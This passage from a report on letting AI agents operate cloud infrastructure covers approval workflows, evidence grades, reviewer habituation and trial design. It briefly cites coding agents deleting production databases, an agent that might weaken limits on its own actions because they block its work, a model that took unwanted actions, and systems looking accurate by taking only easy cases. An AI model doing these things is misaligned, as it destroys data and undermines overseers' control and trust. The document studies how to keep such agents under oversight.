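Even with these controls, the retailer still has to decide which requests a person should see. Cluster Doctor requires a person to review every repair. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, calls this arrangement "in the loop" and argues that the person becomes a bottleneck because agents produce changes faster than people can inspect them. Thoughtworks, the consultancy where he works, also says that checking changes now takes longer than writing them.

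Morris recommends working "on the loop", which means building and improving the agent's "harness", the specifications, tests and guidance that direct it. After the failed reduction to 10 copies, an engineer in the loop would correct the number to 14, while an engineer on the loop would change the agent's tool to use the amount of waiting work instead of the number of messages. Changing the tool takes longer, but it improves every later request, including those for other services.

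On his site Infrastructure as Code, Morris applies the argument to operations, where he thinks engineers' value will lie in "designing the loop, not being the loop". He answers the objection that language models are unreliable by pointing out that people aren't deterministic either, and that teams have always combined reliable and unreliable parts. That's fair, but agents can spread an error much faster than people can. An engineer who misreads message counts will probably resize one service before somebody notices, while an agent responsible for forty services could resize all of them within a minute. The retailer should therefore also limit how many services the agent can change at once.

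Improving the harness after a mistake also works only if the company can tolerate the mistake. The retailer can accept a few minutes of slow answers to find out that the agent uses the wrong signal, but it can't accept losing the order history. It can therefore let the agent resize the assistant within tested limits without asking for approval. For an action that could destroy data, it should either withhold the permission or require case-by-case approval from a person who has enough information to see what would be destroyed.

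Morris expects that agents will eventually suggest improvements to their own harness, and that teams will automatically apply suggestions that score well enough. CNCF similarly expects agents to improve golden paths and write guardrails. An agent with that power could weaken the limits on its own actions, perhaps only because they kept blocking its work. The retailer can let the agent draft rules but allow only people to install them.

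Engineers can test a stricter rule before enforcing it. In Kubernetes' "Audit" setting, the API server records each violation without rejecting the request. If two weeks of records show that the rule would have blocked 30 requests, 28 of them for planned maintenance, the rule needs an exception for maintenance. The records are less useful for a rule that loosens a limit. They can show which requests the old limit rejected, but not what those requests would have done to the service, so a person has to judge whether loosening the limit is worth the risk.

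## How much authority the published evidence supports

Zhao and colleagues found very little evidence of how agents have performed with the kind of freedom a team might consider giving its own. They placed 22 systems built on language models on their scale of authority and graded the tests behind each one. Fourteen were copilots, which only advise, and six were read-only investigators. The other two could make changes, but Zhao and colleagues found no controlled evidence from production for either.

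### The audit of 22 systems

Zhao and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, arXiv and several conference archives, ending in August 2026. They combined search terms for cloud services, failures and agents, then checked the papers that earlier surveys cited and the papers that cited those surveys. They accepted peer-reviewed papers and preprints that dealt with running a service, described the method or industrial system in enough detail, and reported an evaluation or a design framework. They excluded claims that appeared only in marketing. They audited a system only if its test showed both what task it did and how much it could do without human approval.

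The rating reflects what a system did in its test, which may be less than its developers intended. For example, one system writes scripts to repair a service, but its developers tested only whether the scripts worked, so it counts as a copilot.

The two systems that could make changes are STRATUS, whose evidence comes from benchmarks, and Nissist, a Microsoft system for on-call engineers. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system breaks troubleshooting guides into small steps, each with a purpose, an action and links from the possible results to the next step. When an engineer describes a problem, Nissist finds the matching step and either runs it or hands it back to her.

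Twenty on-call engineers handled five incidents, some with Nissist and some by hand. Nissist finished 77.19% of simple incidents and 52.63% of hard ones without human help. It cut the time to mitigation by 98.93% for simple incidents and 94.85% for hard ones. A cut of 98.93% would turn half an hour into about 19 seconds, which is believable only for problems that the guides already cover.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with the study as described. If each engineer handled all five incidents and half of those sessions used Nissist, there were 50 Nissist sessions. But no fraction of 50 or fewer sessions rounds to 77.19%, and An and colleagues don't explain what they counted.

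Nissist's place at the top of the authority scale is also debatable. An and colleagues call it semi-automated, and the one action they describe in detail is a database query, which changes nothing. If most steps in the study were like that, STRATUS is the only system in the audit with a real test of repairs it carried out alone.

### Five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0 to E4 by the setting of the test. They found only one E4 result in all the work they reviewed, and it was for Narya, a 2020 Microsoft system that isn't among the 22 because it has no language model.

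| Grade | Setting | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal without a test | The idea is feasible on paper | Podala Narasimha's design for containing an agent, which has no measurements |
| E1 | A benchmark, including injected faults | One system is more accurate than another on the same cases | STRATUS |
| E2 | Real past incidents, replayed offline | The system copes with realistic cases, though with the benefit of hindsight | A model that suggested causes for more than 40,000 past Microsoft incidents |
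| E3 | A deployment, a trial alongside live work or a user study | People use the system | RCAgent at Alibaba Cloud |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | The system improves results | Narya in Microsoft's Azure cloud |

A grade applies only to the component tested. RCACopilot's data collector ran in production at Microsoft, but that doesn't raise the grade of the language model's diagnoses, which the researchers evaluated offline. A high grade also doesn't mean that the agent performed well. An E4 trial could show that an agent makes outages longer, and the retailer would learn more from that trial than from another high benchmark score.

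Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. Better evidence gets harder to collect as agents gain authority. A read-only agent can be wrong for months and do little harm, but testing repairs in production exposes customers to the mistakes being counted.

### Systems outside the audit

The figure of two in 22 covers only published research. The audit leaves out commercial products known mainly from their makers' claims, such as Komodor's agent, which reportedly repairs routine failures on its own. It also leaves out general coding agents, including those that deleted the databases at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. Many more agents with permission to change production systems are therefore in use than the audit suggests, and some companies may have run controlled comparisons without publishing them.

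Vendors' accounts suggest customers are cautious. In KubeFM's *Trusting AI Agents in Production* (2026), Andrew Lee, a technical marketing engineer at NeuBird, claims agents can already go from an alert to a tested fix and a pull request. He says adoption lags behind, and that most customers want to set thresholds for human approval. His company recommends "earned autonomy", in which an agent first does one narrow task reliably. This is sensible, but a buyer should ask what record the agent must show before it gets the next task.

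### Widening authority and withdrawing it

Zhao and colleagues answer that question with a path that starts from past incidents. The stages look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the team needs before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Investigates past incidents from their records | A comparison with fixed rules, older diagnostic models and what engineers did at the time, covering evidence, cost, speed and cases where the agent declined to answer |
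| Shadow mode | Investigates live alerts, while people make every change | Good results on live alerts, and for each proposed action a preview, an approval step, checks before and after, and a rollback |
| Supervised action | Carries out actions that a person has approved | Repeated success in shadow mode and on a small part of the live system |
| Bounded loop | Carries out a fixed set of reversible actions alone | A kill switch and a route to a person for unfamiliar cases, for as long as the loop runs |

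The first action should be frequent, reversible and easy for software to check. For the retailer, restarting one copy of the order-lookup service meets all three conditions, while deleting unused disks meets none of them reliably.

Zhao and colleagues don't specify how many successes are enough. As a rough minimum, the retailer needs about 300 independent restarts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that fewer than one restart in 100 is wrong ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Those restarts don't show whether the agent handles rollbacks reliably, so rollbacks need their own record. Zhao and colleagues also expect many small permissions, each with its own evidence, rather than one agent that may do everything.

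The team should withdraw a permission when the evidence, the tools or the range of permitted actions changes materially. Suppose the retailer saves money by recording one trace in a hundred instead of all of them. The agent and its model are the same, but it now has far less information, so its old record no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues would return it to shadow mode until it has passed the replay and live tests again. They would do the same if the agent began to attempt more actions without supporting evidence. Other warning signs are frequent rollbacks, rising investigation costs and engineers who often overrule the agent.

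OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar withdrawal. The company paused internal access to a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not covered. It then restored limited access with new tests and with monitoring that can pause a session.

### A week of approvals

At the supervised stage, safety depends largely on the person who approves each action. Suppose the retailer's agents make 200 proposals a week, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The number of wrong changes that get through is

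$$200 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.8) = 2$$

At ten minutes each, the reviews take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. The retailer uses most of an engineer's working week to reduce the number of wrong changes from ten to two.

The 80% catch rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. A reviewer who accepts every change unread is still right 95% of the time, so she gets little feedback that would prompt her to look harder. If her attention slips and she catches only 60% of the errors, four wrong changes get through each week, but the approval records look the same.

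Studies of engineers suggest that this happens. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review pull requests from coding agents, reviewers' approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot (241 reviewers) and 3.8 for Devin (95 reviewers). Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more. Approvals could also rise because the agents improved, but the study's analysis of review comments points more towards habit than well-founded trust. The pull requests contained code, so the size of the effect may differ for infrastructure repairs.

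In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing information from their agents because of time pressure, tiredness or the amount of it. Microsoft advises teams to let Azure SRE Agent act alone once they have consistently approved its proposals, but consistent approval may only mean that a team has stopped reading them. The results of the approved actions would be better evidence of whether the agent should act alone.

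Poorly designed requests make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often approval prevented it.

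### Reviewing fewer proposals more carefully

One remedy is to ask reviewers for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and contrasts a system that asks five times a day with one that asks five hundred times. After three hundred harmless requests, a reviewer is likely to approve a dangerous one just as automatically. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

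Suppose 40 of the retailer's 200 weekly proposals could do serious harm and the other 160 are easy to undo, with an error rate of 5% in both groups. Engineers now spend 20 minutes on each of the 40, which raises the share of errors they catch to 95%, and the other 160 go ahead without review.

| | Review all 200 | Review only the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per week | 33 hours | 13 hours |
| Minor errors that get through | 1.6 | 8 |
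| Serious errors that get through | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The total number of errors rises from 2 to 8.1, but serious errors fall by three-quarters. If undoing a minor error causes 20 minutes of disruption, the extra minor errors add 128 minutes a week. Reviewing only the 40 proposals reduces total disruption if a serious error causes more than about 430 minutes of it ($128/0.3$). It saves 20 hours of review either way. The retailer should sort the proposals by the kind of action rather than by the agent's own risk score.

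The retailer should measure the catch rate in such a calculation, which it can do by adding wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a similar method to compare approval screens, with 80 volunteers who each approve or deny 12 actions, some unsafe and some legitimate. The retailer's test proposals must never reach the cluster, even if a reviewer accepts them. The retailer should tell reviewers afterwards which proposals were tests, or they may think the agent is worse than it is.

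### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists knew about these problems long before AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers automated whatever they could in chemical plants and aircraft and left the rest to people. The irony is that a more advanced control system can make the human operator more important, because the remaining work is the part nobody knew how to automate.

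Automation often leaves people with the task of watching it, which they do badly. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring for rare faults therefore has to be automatic, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails.

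An operator also can't check every decision of a system that works faster and weighs more information than she does. She can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. An engineer who approves a repair based on forty queries she hasn't read is in the same position. Zhao and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for the risk that people will accept a fluent but uncertain diagnosis. They suggest requiring reviewers to open the evidence before approving, and treating very short reviews as a warning sign.

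Loss of skill is a slower problem. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and knowledge they don't use becomes hard to recall. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Even skilled operators need time to understand what a process is doing, so manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift. An engineer who takes over from an agent during an outage doesn't have that time, and the agent may already have changed several things.

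She recommended regular practice, either on the real plant for a short time in each shift or on a simulator, and training in general strategies for faults nobody has seen before. The most successful systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely have to step in. At the retailer, engineers could practise by handling every tenth routine incident without the agent. The recent studies of coding agents measure approval, not whether engineers can still diagnose a failure alone, so the evidence that platform engineers are losing this skill is much weaker than the evidence that they stop reading what they approve.

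Bainbridge also gives a reason not to add a human check by default. In one study she cites, performance was worse with a computer's help because operators still made the decision themselves and then also had to check the computer's answer.

### The case for acting without approval

Machines can fail while a repair waits for approval. *Deoxys* (2024), which deals with unhealthy machines in a large cloud, points out that finding a root cause can take hours or even days, so operators have to choose a repair before they know what is wrong. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes an Azure machine that software had given a 70% chance of failing soon. Nobody moved the customers' virtual machines off it, and 31 hours later it crashed, taking 17 of them offline. Azure took 74 minutes to recreate them elsewhere.

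The retailer can estimate whether approval is worth the delay. Suppose 20 of its 200 weekly proposals are urgent repairs, and an engineer takes 15 minutes to approve each one. Customers then wait an extra 300 minutes a week in total. If one of the 20 repairs is wrong on average and reviewers catch 80% of wrong repairs, approval prevents 0.8 wrong repairs a week. Approval is therefore worth the delay only if a wrong repair would make customers wait more than 375 extra minutes ($300/0.8$). If a reliable undo limits that wait to 20 minutes, approval makes customers wait longer overall.

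Zhao and colleagues cite classic studies that identified human operators' actions as a prominent source of outages, so a fair test of an agent compares it with engineers under real working conditions, including when they are tired at three in the morning. However, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers wrongly treat variation in how people work as a flaw to remove, when few safety measures would work without it. An engineer who ignores a written procedure may cause an outage, but she may also be ignoring it because she has noticed that it doesn't fit the failure.

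Bounded automation already runs at large scale, too. Narya moved customers' virtual machines and restarted computers in Azure for 15 months, and Levy and colleagues report that it reduced interruptions by 26% compared with the fixed rules it replaced. About one in five of its predictions was a false alarm, but its actions were mild enough that it still helped. Microsoft's *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* says a successor, in operation since 2024, has reduced reboots by more than 36%. Even Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary for failures that develop within seconds.

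These successes are stronger evidence for automatic action than for agents. Narya chooses from a short list of actions that engineers defined, and it can't invent a new one when none of them works. A language model that chooses from a similar list deserves some of the same confidence, once someone has tested how well it chooses. An agent with a command line can take actions outside any list, and Narya's record provides almost no evidence about how well that would work.

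### A trial that could reach E4

Narya also shows how to run the missing experiment. When it predicted that a machine would fail, it randomly chose one of several actions, then counted how often customers' virtual machines were interrupted afterwards. Earlier tests had not always predicted the results. For one kind of disk error, restarting the host system while preserving the virtual machines had looked promising offline, but in production it failed on all 51 machines because they didn't meet its preconditions.

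A trial of an agent could compare it with usual practice on one kind of incident, such as pods that keep crashing after a release. Software would assign each alert at random to the agent or the on-call engineer. The agent would be allowed to restart pods or roll back the release on its own, and the engineer would use her normal tools. The assignment should be random because an engineer who could choose would probably give the agent the easy cases.

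Several details from Narya carry over:

- The same service stays in the same group throughout. If order lookup crashes three times because of one leak, the second crash depends partly on how somebody dealt with the first. Narya kept repeat predictions for a machine in one group for this reason.
- The clock starts at the assignment, not at the first action. Otherwise, an agent that investigates for twenty minutes before a quick restart would look fast.
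- Harm counts wherever it appears. Narya included interruptions on the machines that received the moved workloads. The retailer should include slower checkouts, lost GPU time and failures that return within a month.

An incident still counts in the agent's group if an engineer has to take over from the agent. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can seem more accurate by attempting only easy incidents or passing unresolved work to people. Whoever judges the harm shouldn't know which group an incident belonged to.

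The number of incidents needed depends on how much recovery times vary. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a true difference of $\delta$ between the groups, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If $\sigma$ is 40 minutes and the agent saves ten, that is about 250 incidents in each group. With ten suitable incidents a week, the retailer would need 50 weeks, and longer if a few services cause most of them. Azure's scale made this much quicker. Half of Narya's completed experiments reached a result within about 30 days, though one took 140.

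Detecting rare harm would take a far larger trial. To detect a rise in serious side effects from 1% to 2% of incidents, each group would need about 2,300 incidents, which would take the retailer almost nine years. Several companies could pool their results, or a cloud provider could run the trial across its customers with their consent. Until then, a trial that shows faster recovery would not settle whether the agent causes rare harm, so the agent should not be able to take irreversible actions during the trial.

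A third group, in which the agent acts only after an engineer approves, would be worth the extra incidents the trial would need, because it would show directly whether approval prevents enough harm to justify the delay. All three groups need the same stopping rule, such as pausing the trial after any loss of data. The agent's model, instructions and tools should also stay fixed, because changing the model halfway through would split the trial into two smaller ones.
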